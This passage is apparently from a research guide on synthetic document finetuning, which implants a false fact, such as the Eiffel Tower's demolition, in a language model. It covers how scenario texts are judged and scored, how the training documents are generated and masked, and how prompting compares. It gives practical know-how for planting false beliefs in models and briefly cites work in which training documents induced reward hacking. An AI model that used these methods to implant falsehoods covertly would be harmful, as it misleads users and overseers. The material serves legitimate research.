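A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but a person or a model has to read free text such as a diary. The usual solution is a *judge model*, a second language model that compares each text with descriptions of the false world and the true world. Sutradhar and Roger's judge labels each text as fitting the false world, fitting the true world, or ambiguous. For scenarios, these labels become *follows*, *reverts* and *unclear*.

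Let *F*, *R* and *U* be the number of scenarios with each label. There are two ways to turn them into a follow rate:

*F* / (*F* + *R*), which drops the unclear texts, or

*F* / (*F* + *R* + *U*), which keeps them.

Suppose a trained model writes 200 scenarios, of which 60 follow the injected fact, 90 revert and 50 are unclear. The follow rate is 60/150, or 40%, excluding the unclear texts and 60/200, or 30%, including them. If every unclear text turned out to follow the fact, the rate would be 110/200, or 55%.

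Slocum and colleagues drop unclear answers. This is defensible, since a text that doesn't show whether the model followed the false fact may reflect a poor prompt more than a poor injection. But dropping these answers hides how common they are and can distort the comparison with the unmodified model. The second row of this table is also invented.

| | Follows | Reverts | Unclear | Follow rate, unclear dropped | Follow rate, all scenarios |
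|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 60 | 90 | 50 | 40% | 30% |
| Unmodified model | 10 | 20 | 170 | 33% | 5% |

When all 200 texts are counted, the trained model follows the injected fact six times as often as the untrained model, but dropping the unclear texts makes the training appear to have had almost no effect. The 33% is based on only 30 texts, which a reader can't tell from the percentage alone.

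Leaving out refusals has a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' study, the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the open questions about recent events, compared with 50% for the unmodified one, so the two scores cover different sets of answers. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by dividing by the total number of fact-question pairs, which gives all their models the same denominator. The safest course is to publish all three counts so that readers can calculate either rate.

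Scoring also needs a rule for long texts that follow the injected fact only partly. Slocum and colleagues' judge for open questions labels an answer unclear if it contains substantial elements of both worlds, while their judges for downstream tasks and Fermi estimates go by the most important parts. For counterfactual history, it would make sense to count any clear contradiction of the injected fact as a reversion, because the test is meant to detect these lapses.

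Under that rule, longer scenarios are more likely to count as reverting. If each page has an independent 2% chance of a lapse, a one-page scenario has a 2% chance of reverting, while a twenty-page one has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The experimenter should compare models on texts of similar length and record how many lapses each text contains and where they occur.

### Counting what the texts leave out

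Many scenarios will never mention the tower, so the judge needs an instruction for scoring them. Slocum and colleagues wrote different instructions for different tasks. Their judge for causal implications counts silence about the false fact as agreement with the true one. Their judge for Fermi estimates counts silence as unclear, a rule the instructions label an "important change". Their judge for downstream tasks calls an answer unclear whenever there is doubt.

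These rules alone can change a score. If the 50 unclear texts in the invented example were silent ones, the causal-implications rule would count them as reversions and give a follow rate of 30%. The Fermi rule would drop them and give 40%. The Fermi judge also requires specific details from the false account. If a model assumed hotter ovens and raised its bakery budget accordingly, but never gave a temperature, its answer would count as unclear, even though the injected fact had changed the budget, which is the kind of effect the task was meant to detect.

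For the tower, silence is often the right response. People who live in a city without a tower don't keep remarking that it isn't there. One silent text says little, but the proportion of silent texts can say a lot. Suppose the unmodified model mentions a standing tower in 70% of its Paris scenes and the trained model in 20% (also invented figures). Reversion has then fallen by

(70 − 20) / 70 ≈ 71%,

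even if no scene says that the tower has gone. A judge that dropped every silent text would throw away most of this evidence.

The fall could have other causes, such as the trained model writing shorter scenes or no longer describing landmarks. Mentions of Notre-Dame and the Louvre should hold steady, so counting them would help to rule these causes out. Checking the scenes set in 1900 would also help.

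Training can instead raise the count. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF makes a model bring up the injected subject more often. A model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might cite the drug when asked a general question about how US regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Changes to the training reduced this tendency, but their final models still mentioned the injected subject somewhat more often than the unmodified one. A model trained on the tower's demolition might likewise mention it whenever it describes a walk along the Seine. A bare count of the words "Eiffel Tower" would then rise even though the model was following the injected fact, so the experimenter has to count mentions of a standing tower and a demolished one separately.

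### How many texts, and who checks the judge

A model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce an itinerary that leaves out the tower on one run and one that includes dinner there on the next. An experimenter can therefore learn very little from one text per prompt. Sutradhar and Roger sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and ask six to eight questions of each kind about each of 25 facts.

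Texts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which widens the confidence interval for the follow rate. If the 200 invented scenarios were independent, the standard error of the 30% follow rate would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of texts per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten prompts, 20 texts from each and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large and the interval widens to about 16% to 44%. Spreading the same 200 texts over forty prompts would give about 21% to 39%, so adding prompts improves precision more than adding texts per prompt.

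Neither kind of repetition shows whether a method would work on another fact. The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' main results are standard deviations across facts, which show how much the outcome depends on the choice of fact. Three of their four classes contain only five facts each. If scores within one of these classes had a standard deviation of 30 points, the class average would have a standard error of 30/√5, or about 13 points, however many texts the model wrote about each fact.

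The judge makes mistakes too. It is a language model trained on text about the real Paris, and it may miss a reference to the tower, such as "the view from the second platform", that a careful reader would catch. Telling it which world is real might also bias its labels. Slocum and colleagues tell the judge this for causal implications and Fermi estimates, but Sutradhar and Roger do not.

Sutradhar and Roger also checked a sample of the judge's output by hand. In a scenario test, the readers should label texts without knowing the judge's answer or which model wrote them, and should read extra silent and mixed texts, where errors are most likely. Their labels give two error rates that the experimenter can use to correct the score. If the judge labels a share *s* of the texts that truly follow as following, and wrongly does the same to a share *e* of the others, then

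true follow rate = (observed rate − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

If the judge correctly flags 90% of the scenarios that follow the injected fact (*s*) and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't (*e*), an observed rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 25%. With the same judge, an unmodified model that never followed the injected fact would have an observed rate of 10%. The two models write different kinds of text, so the judge may make different mistakes on each, and the readers who check its scores need a sample from both.

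## Injecting the fact by fine-tuning on synthetic documents

After fixing the test prompts, the experimenter can make the training documents. Wang and colleagues described the usual procedure on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in April 2025. They adapted it from two earlier alignment projects and added a revision step. Slocum and colleagues based their version on it.

### From one description to 40,000 documents

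The procedure starts with the universe context, which Wang and colleagues condense into a short list of *key facts*. For the Eiffel Tower, these might be that Paris took the tower down in 1909, that its permit had run out, that the army had already moved its transmitter, and that gardens replaced it. A language model then does the following for each key fact:

1. It lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as an archive catalogue, an engineering textbook or a biography of Eiffel.
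2. It turns each type into specific ideas, such as a catalogue entry for the contractor's invoices.
3. It writes several full documents for each idea.
4. It criticizes each document and rewrites it.

In a made-up example, four key facts with 50 document types per fact, 20 ideas per type and ten documents per idea would produce 40,000 documents.

Striking out guidebooks, travel columns and city budgets as document types in the first step leaves fewer documents to filter for held-out consequences later.

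Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a drastic difference, and that for some facts it determined whether fine-tuning implanted the belief at all. In June 2025 they published a correction. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision was removing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision still helps, but more modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helps, but a second round adds nothing or makes the result slightly worse.

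A language model asked for thousands of documents also tends to repeat itself. One team that uses SDF in alignment tests found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic documents. The team then gave the writing model a list of names and phrases to avoid and put randomly generated names into its instructions.

Invented details do help identify recall. If a scenario names a foreman who exists only in the training documents, the model is probably recalling those documents and may not have inferred anything. Slocum and colleagues' trained model showed this kind of recall when it cited the hedge fund's 23% improvement while estimating tuition income.

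### Training on the documents

The training itself is ordinary next-token prediction. For a document with tokens *x*₁, …, *x*_T, the model minimizes the loss

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*M*) Σ *m*_t log *p*_θ(*x*_t | *x*₁, …, *x*_(t−1)),

where *θ* stands for the weights being trained, *m*_t is 1 for a token that counts towards the loss and 0 for one the experimenter has masked, and *M* is the number of tokens that count. Suppose a document has reached the words "the city took down the tower in" and the next token is "1909". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.001, the token adds about 6.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds only about 0.1.

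The formula does not refer to truth, so the model could reduce its loss either by changing what it predicts about Paris in general or by learning only that documents of a certain kind contain this claim. A critic of SDF made a similar objection, comparing the model to a party member in Soviet Russia who learns what *Pravda* prints and repeats it on the right occasions. One of Wang's co-authors replied that the training does not rehearse the assistant's answers. The model trains on text resembling web pages, not conversations, yet the assistant then gives the false claim in its answers. The claim therefore carries over from one kind of text to another, but experiments are needed to show how far.

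Updating all the weights of a large model is expensive, so both groups mostly use *low-rank adapters*, often called LoRA. The original weight matrix *W* stays frozen, and training learns a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here the matrix *B* has only *r* columns, the matrix *A* has only *r* rows, and *α* scales the correction. The number *r* is the *rank* of the adapter. Some weight matrices in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, are 8,192 by 8,192, with about 67 million weights. At rank 64, *A* and *B* together have about one million, or 1.6% as many. Wang and colleagues used rank 64 with *α* = 128, which doubles the product *BA*.

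Even a much smaller adapter can inject a fact if it is trained for long enough. Slocum and colleagues found that rank-1 adapters did much worse than rank-64 adapters after one pass through the documents but gave strong results after ten. Training all the weights, known as full fine-tuning, can work better still. Wang and colleagues found that it did at least as well as LoRA on all their measures for egregious facts in Llama 3.3 70B. A model that fails to learn about the missing tower through a small adapter might therefore learn it with more training or with full fine-tuning.

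In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues inject one fact at a time into the version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta had already trained as an assistant. They train each model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages from C4, a public dataset. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens each, for a total of roughly 20 million tokens per fact. Generating them cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

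Training an assistant on raw documents can damage its habits as an assistant, such as ending a reply at the right point. The documents can instead be introduced before the assistant training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this with synthetic documents about a model's intended values, training on them between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. An experimenter could do the same with the tower documents, but would then have to do the assistant training too.

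### What the marker and the web pages prevent

If every training document is about the Eiffel Tower, the model can reduce its loss by predicting mentions of the tower in any text. Slocum and colleagues call the resulting tendency to bring up the injected subject *salience*.

The tendency also appears in the model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues checked this for SDF by running a small model on 2,000 samples of unrelated web text before and after the training. The average change in its activations contained information about the injected fact. When they added more of that change to the trained model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the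 synthetic documents.

They reduce salience in two ways. They mix in the web pages, so only half the training documents concern the injected fact. They also put the marker "DOCTAG" at the start of each synthetic document and mask it from the loss, so the model reads the marker but doesn't learn to write it.

The proportion of training documents about the tower suggests why the marker helps. Without the web pages, all the documents are about the tower, and adding the web pages lowers the proportion to 50%. Once the synthetic documents carry the marker, nearly all the marked documents are about the tower and almost none of the unmarked ones are. The model can therefore predict both kinds well without expecting the tower everywhere. A user's request contains no marker, so it looks more like an ordinary web page.

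The danger is that the model will tie the fact to the marker and ignore the fact everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues found that their two measures had little effect on how deeply the model believed the fact. But masking the marker seems to matter. When they left it in the loss, belief weakened, especially on Context Comparison and on questions about causal implications, though they don't explain why.

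The team that noticed the recurring name Sarah Chen had the opposite problem, in that its models could state an injected fact when asked but often failed to use it in tasks where it mattered. To make the models bring up the fact more readily, the team dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages too.

The documents worked better when they were more like the test. If the test involved rewriting a TypeScript program, a general document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might have no effect. Documents about what those regulators require when someone rewrites TypeScript services were more effective. The most effective change was to paste the test prompts at the top of the training documents, but some models then began to write like raw web text and became much worse assistants.

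These changes suit a team that needs a model to act on a fact, but they can spoil a scenario test. Pasting "Plan three days in Paris" above documents about the demolition would practically teach the model the answer. Dropping the marker and the web pages is less harmful, but a higher follow rate might then come from salience alone. An experimenter could train one model with these measures and another without them, then give both the same prompts. If only the model trained without the measures leaves the tower out of its itineraries, the other model may have learned the fact but failed to apply it. The diary from Lyon would show whether the extra salience also makes a model mention the missing tower where nobody would.

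### Which documents work best

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents matter by starting with a poor set. Some documents contradicted the universe context, some were vague about the injected fact, and some contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the documents with a different goal each time. Making them consistent with the universe context, or making them state its content more directly, greatly increased belief. Making them more realistic helped much less.

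The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues edited their finished documents to replace the invented people and institutions with famous real ones or believable fictional ones, or to remove all such affiliations. None of these changes affected how far the model accepted the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

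This result is a little surprising, because earlier work had suggested that models learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable. However, all the synthetic documents supported the same false fact, so the training data never included a reliable source that contradicted an unreliable one. For the tower, the result suggests that an experimenter needn't imitate *Le Figaro*, but it doesn't show what would happen if half the newspapers reported that the tower was still standing.

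Document diversity matters most for a scenario test. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. The least diverse training set contained only paraphrases of the universe context. More diversity hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in downstream tasks, causal implications and Fermi estimates.

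An experimenter who relied on direct tests could easily miss this. Wang and colleagues found that a million tokens of paraphrases worked about as well as as many tokens of revised documents on Generative Distinguish. That test only requires the model to choose between two accounts, without applying the fact to a new subject.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. But a more diverse set also covers more subjects, so it is more likely to contain something close to a test question, and part of the improvement could come from the model remembering that text. The random split of consequences described earlier would help separate the two explanations. If diversity improves answers only about consequences that appear in the documents, wider coverage probably explains the gain.

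Adding diaries, letters and travel writing to the training set might help the model apply the tower's absence more widely, but a genre used in training can no longer test whether the model does so in unfamiliar genres. A reasonable compromise is to train on many genres and reserve a few for the test scenarios.

The tone of the documents can also cause problems. Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in their synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. Asking the trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to state the injected fact. They recommend against presenting the fact as unexpected. A Parisian writing in 1950 would have no reason to be surprised that the city lacked a tower demolished 41 years earlier, so a document that expresses surprise reads as if it came from our world.

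The direction of the effect can also depend on what the documents imply about their subject. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack but contained no examples of it doing so. This training could increase or decrease reward hacking, depending on the documents. The results are preliminary and concern behaviour rather than historical facts, but they are a reason not to assume that every mention of the demolition will help. It would be sensible to remove documents that treat the demolition as a rumour, a rejected proposal or alternative history.

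### How much false text is enough

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. The models typically began to agree with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they did well on direct questions about subtle falsehoods and false events before the cutoff. Performance on egregious falsehoods and on Context Comparison kept improving with more documents.

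Reusing a smaller set of documents can save money. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of distinct documents, so the model saw each one more often. This worked almost as well for the more plausible facts but worse for egregious ones, such as the claim that human reviewers always ignore code below a comment telling them to ignore it. For that claim, the score on open questions was 50% with 2,000 documents each seen about twenty times, compared with 80% with 40,000 documents each seen once. Since the missing Eiffel Tower is also egregious, using 40,000 documents is the safer choice.

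These figures apply to documents that all support the false fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied what happens when some of the training text supports the truth. For each of 52 simple facts, they paired the true answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 1922 for the end of the First World War. They then trained models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on short texts in several styles, varying the share that contained the false answers.

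| Share of training texts with the false answer | Share of model answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upward, which overstates the result at 50%. At every share, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither option, so the false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than with answers that matched neither.

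The table gives reason to worry about SDF drafts that revert to the actual fact. If many documents about the demolition also describe today's visitors riding the lift to the top, the injection could be much weaker than expected from the number of documents. The ordinary web pages are less of a concern because, although a few of the 40,000 will probably mention the real tower, tens of thousands of synthetic documents will contradict them.

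Churina and colleagues' models often switched abruptly to the false answer, sometimes after preferring the true one for a long stretch of training. When trained only on false texts, the models shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. At the stated batch size, that is about a million tokens spread over 52 facts, although the paper gives a figure ten times smaller. A model that still describes the standing tower after 5,000 documents may therefore be close to changing, and testing it at several points in training would reveal this.

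Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized ones. In RippleEdits, by contrast, edits to popular subjects did worse, but the two tests measured different things. Churina and colleagues mostly examined whether a model preferred one short answer to another, while RippleEdits tested the consequences of a change. It may be easy to get a model to answer that Paris has no Eiffel Tower, but much harder to remove the tower from everything else it writes about Paris.

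### Why another study favours questions and answers

Some results seem to count against training on documents at all. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran nearly 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They taught the models facts through question-and-answer pairs, conversations, worked reasoning problems or Wikipedia-style articles, and tested each model on six kinds of task.

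Question-and-answer pairs were generally the best training format, and articles were among the worst. The pairs beat articles even when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. The models were also poor at multi-step reasoning with what they had learned, even when they could state the fact on request and had trained on examples of similar reasoning. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024. After 40 passes through the articles, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

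However, the two studies set very different tasks.

| | Slocum and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per model | One, described at length | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Training text per fact | About 20 million tokens | About 10,000 characters, or some 2,500 tokens |
| Relation to existing knowledge | Usually contradicts it | New details, chosen to avoid conflicts |
| Typical document | Returns repeatedly to one false account | An article may contain dozens of separate details |

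Slocum and colleagues provide about 8,000 times as much text for each injected fact as Zhao and colleagues. The difference is still very large after allowing for repeated passes over the data and for the several claims in each universe context. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusions to small datasets and expect different patterns when fine-tuning approaches the scale of further pretraining. Most of their models were trained on far less text per fact than the one to five million tokens at which Slocum and colleagues began to see an effect.

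Documents also differ in how many facts they contain. One of Zhao and colleagues' articles describes a mountain shrub, giving its altitude, local rainfall, stem length, seed count, germination rate and many other figures. The fact to be learned, that the plant grows in 142 valleys, appears once among them. An SDF document about the tower would contain far fewer competing facts.

The two studies agree better where they overlap. Slocum and colleagues found that plain explanatory text, the closest thing in their study to an encyclopedia article, worked less well than varied documents even with the same number of tokens. They also found that synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's. So conversations are a workable alternative, though they give SDF no clear advantage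 when there is plenty of text.

The finding about reasoning is harder to dismiss, because a scenario test depends on the model using a fact that the prompt doesn't mention. In one of Zhao and colleagues' problems, the model has to say how many members of the Australian parliament a diplomat might realistically meet in four years. The relevant fact is that Brenton Browder, an obscure High Commissioner, met 107. They kept only problems that a model not fine-tuned on the facts could solve in all five attempts when given them in its prompt, so the problems were solvable. But putting the fact in the prompt also draws attention to Browder. Someone who had read about him last year might believe it all and still not think of him when answering.

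For this reason, the result probably matters more for some tower scenarios than others. A model asked for a Paris itinerary already tends to recall the Eiffel Tower, so it has an obvious chance to apply what it learned. Estimating the city's income from tourism is closer to the Browder problem, because the model can produce a reasonable total without recalling individual sights.

Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they taught a model more facts, even with proportionally more data, which supports injecting only one fact at a time. Numbers were harder to learn than other details, and models often gave a wrong figure of about the right size. A model might therefore learn that Paris demolished the tower but put the date at 1911. Its itinerary for a tourist today should still count as following the injected fact, so the judge's instructions need to treat the demolition and its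 exact date separately.

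## Stating the fact in the prompt instead

An experimenter can also state in the prompt that Paris dismantled the Eiffel Tower in 1909, instead of fine-tuning the model on the 40,000 documents. The model may then leave the tower out of a guidebook, even though its weights still encode that the tower is standing. Fine-tuning results therefore need a prompted comparison, to show how high the follow rate can be when the false fact appears only in the prompt.

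To make the comparison demanding, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's first message) for each false fact, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Like the fine-tuned model, the prompted model used the false fact widely in downstream tasks, causal questions and Fermi estimates, but the prompted model's belief collapsed under challenge. If they had scored only those tasks, a single prompt would have looked like a good substitute for fine-tuning.

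The prompted run also helps to explain a low follow rate. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Fact absent from the prompt | Fact stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model | 50% | 85% |

The unmodified model can usually write about Paris without the tower when the prompt mentions the demolition. The fine-tuned model's 50% therefore suggests that the training didn't fully work, or that the model uses the fact only when something in the prompt points to it. If the unmodified model had also scored only 50% with the demolition in its prompt, the fine-tuned result would look much better, because the model would be bad at writing consistently about any altered history. For a fair comparison, the prompt should contain the whole universe context, since the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of documents based on it.

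### Vegetarian cats

A model may need very little reasoning to follow a stated premise. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022) tested five early language models with such premises, and their 2023 revision reports the same main results. One item supposes that cats are vegetarians, then begins a sentence about what families would feed them. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word.

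On the larger of the two sets of items, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fitted the premise 71.3% of the time, and the other four models did so 34% to 67% of the time. When the text stated the true fact instead, for example that cats are carnivores, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fitted the false premise (in this example, cabbages) only 2.5% of the time.

But a model could get this right just by making "cabbages" more likely whenever "vegetarians" appears nearby. To check, the researchers kept the vegetarian premise and began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right answer. GPT-3's preference for cabbages fell to 28.0%. The other models' figures changed by less than nine points, so they were probably responding to the word "vegetarians" and largely ignoring how the sentence used it. GPT-3 was only a partial exception, since its figure fell only from 68.8% to 56.2% on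 the smaller set, drawn from experiments with human readers.

The models also overrode a fact more readily when they had learned it well. This may be because well-known facts also appear more often in hypothetical sentences, which gave the models more examples to imitate. A false premise about the Eiffel Tower may therefore be fairly easy for a model to follow when it is stated in the prompt, even though the tower's fame makes the same claim hard to inject by fine-tuning.

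These models are far too old to show how well a current one reasons, but the "In reality" control is still useful. After a prompted model has written its guidebook, the experimenter can ask what a visitor to Paris would really find at the site. If the model was only playing along, it should answer that the tower is still standing, whereas a fine-tuned model that believes in the demolition should still describe the tower as gone.

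### 220 what-if questions

*The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a newer and more open-ended test of how well models follow a stated premise. The researchers collected candidate questions from sites such as AlternateHistory, Quora and xkcd's *What If*, and rejected 64% of them. Of the 220 questions they kept, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 concern both. None has a single correct answer. The model writes a free-form explanation, and a judge model, GPT-5.4, scores it in two ways.

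For the *Process Metric*, GPT-5.4 first breaks the answer into separate claims and draws arrows between those that the answer connects. The result is a causal graph of the answer. In a sample question about American women flying combat missions in the Second World War, one arrow might run from women having combat records to the armed forces finding it harder to dismiss them afterwards. The judge then looks at each causal arrow *e* and gives it a score *s*(*e*) of 1 if the answer clearly states that connection, or 0 if it doesn't. With *E* causal arrows in the graph,

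PM = (1/*E*) Σ *s*(*e*).

The *Rubric Metric* uses a list of requirements written for each question, such as staying faithful to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The judge scores each of the *n* requirements from 1 to 10, and

RM = (1/10*n*) Σ *S*_j,

where *S*_j is the score on requirement *j*. The sample answer about women pilots scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, for an RM of 0.50. It lost most on the first requirement because it described the effects of the change but never explained what earlier change would have led the United States to allow women into combat. A universe context would have supplied that explanation.

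The final score is the average of the two metrics, expressed as a percentage. The Process Metric measures only whether the answer supports its own causal claims. An answer that slipped back into real history and explained it clearly could still score well on it, so detecting the slip depends on the rubric.

The benchmark calls a departure from the premise *premise drift*. This mostly means the same thing as reversion, though an answer could also drift into a different hypothetical world.

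| Model | Final score | Drift among answers scoring below 60 | Estimated drift among all 220 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.62 | 14.5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.11 | 30.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.33 | 38.8% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.12 | 35.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.26 | 38.8% | 27% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.99 | 38.6% | 28% |

The published drift rates cover only weak answers, so they overstate how often a model drifts in general. The last column is an estimate from the published percentages. GPT-5.5's rates for five kinds of failure all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 69, which suggests that 69 of its answers scored below 60 and that ten of those drifted. The same reasoning gives the estimates in the other rows. These estimates are minimums, because the penalty for drift limits the rubric score to 60 but doesn't affect the process score, so an answer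 can drift and still score above 60.

Even so, the best model seems to have kept to the premise in most of its answers. A more common fault in every model was the *causal gap*, where an answer gives a plausible consequence without explaining how the premise would lead to it. Causal gaps appeared in 49% (GPT-5.5) to 70% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of each model's weak answers. A scenario that never mentions the Eiffel Tower might likewise follow the injected fact and still be poor counterfactual history.

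GPT-5.5 did worse on history and society than on science and technology, averaging 59.7 and 68.4 respectively across the two metrics. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised its overall score to 67.25. Its process score rose by about eleven points on historical questions but fell by about nine on scientific ones, so the change in the overall score understates how much the prompt affected performance in each subject.

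Longer, open-ended answers also seem much harder than short ones. On IfQA, an older benchmark of what-if questions with short answers, the same six models scored between 90% and 93%.

The scoring is reasonably reliable for comparing models. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a second judge, ranked all six models in the same order and changed their scores by 0.63 points on average. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human judgments, compared with 0.94 between the human judges. Nobody appears to have published WhatIfBench scores for newer models, so 64.62 is out of date as a measure of the best AI can do.

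### Asking a model to forget

A what-if question states what has changed. A model has more difficulty ignoring something it has learned when the prompt doesn't specify what to ignore.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that tell a model its knowledge ends in an earlier year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), a follow-up that looks for better prompts, reproduces one of these prompts, which tells the model that its memory stops on December 31 of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything after that date.

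Such prompts worked about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 knowledge cutoff in the prompt was asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them. An answer of 2021 reflects the pandemic, even though the question never mentions it.

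This is close to a scenario test, since a request for a Paris itinerary doesn't mention the demolition either. Models that reason before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o. The newest of these models is from 2025, so current ones may do better. The tower is an easier case in one respect, because a prompt about the demolition names the thing that has changed.

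Wilkens tried this kind of instruction on fiction and had GPT-5 write 1,400 opening chapters for novels that might compete for a literary prize. Of the prompts, 1,200 included an instruction to write as if in a particular year from 2005 to 2016 and to avoid later events. The other 200 gave no year.

Wilkens then used cosine similarity to compare the chapters' content, style and form. If the year had affected the writing, the dated chapters should have resembled one another more than they resembled the undated ones. The average similarity was 0.580 among the dated chapters, 0.581 among the undated ones and 0.580 between the two groups. None of the differences was statistically significant.

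But human fiction hardly changed over those years either. When Wilkens compared real prize-nominated novels from before and after 2011, the average similarities differed by only 0.001 within the two periods and 0.004 between them. A model that imitated each year perfectly might therefore have produced almost the same result.

The design may also have hidden an effect. Every prompt, dated or not, included a biography of an imaginary author written as if in 2010, so even the undated prompts hinted at the period. A single similarity score for a chapter of some 10,000 words would also probably miss a character in 2006 using an app from 2014, which is the kind of error a scenario test is meant to catch.

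GPT-5 did respond to other parts of the prompt. When the prompt only asked for a first chapter, its chapters had an average similarity of 0.682, so the biographies and detailed instructions made them much more varied. Wilkens concludes that real counterfactual simulation will require changes deeper than the prompt. That may well be right, but the Olympics question supports it better than the novels do.

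Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) describes a similar project by an unnamed scholar and explains that a model asked to go back to 2005 retains information about later events and makes only a few adjustments to its general idea of contemporary fiction. The scholar also found that the model tended not to reproduce the open racism of the 1920s. The same tendency could affect a request for a collaborationist newspaper from occupied Paris, regardless of what information the model had about the tower.

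### One model for any false fact

Sutradhar and Roger combined prompting with fine-tuning in a method they call *prompt-conditioned SDF*. Ordinary SDF trains a new model for each false fact, but they wanted a single model that would believe whatever statement appeared inside a "facts" tag in its prompt.

Each training example is a tag containing a fact, followed by a synthetic document that takes the fact for granted. As with the DOCTAG marker, the experimenters mask the tag from the loss, so the model learns to predict only the document.

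The fact changes from one example to the next, so memorizing any one fact helps only a little. The model can do better by learning a general rule, which is to write as though the statement in the tag were true. The main version is based on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and was trained on 1,025 facts, with about 500 documents for each.

Training on documents alone led the model to mention the tag in its answers and to assert false facts when there was no tag. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and trained the model to answer them as the original model had. They also included some documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that the fact was false.

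They then tested the model on facts it had never trained on. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never gave the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B often went along with a false fact in the tag but nearly always attributed it to the prompt, so it scored close to zero.

One test comes close to counterfactual history. In the tag, the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale, and the question was how its route and passengers would differ from those of an Atlantic crossing. A model trained in this way added details that were not in the prompt, writing that the ship had sailed from Southampton to Honolulu, on a route that opened in 1923, with more Hawaiian and Asian passengers.

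Belief in new facts rose with the number of facts used in training. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The rise is roughly *log-linear*, meaning that each tenfold increase in the number of facts adds about the same amount. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, the two published figures give

belief rate ≈ 0.65 + 0.105 × log₁₀(*n*/100),

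where *n* is the number of training facts. The same line would reach about 0.97 at 100,000 facts, and it would have to flatten soon after that because the rate can't exceed 1.

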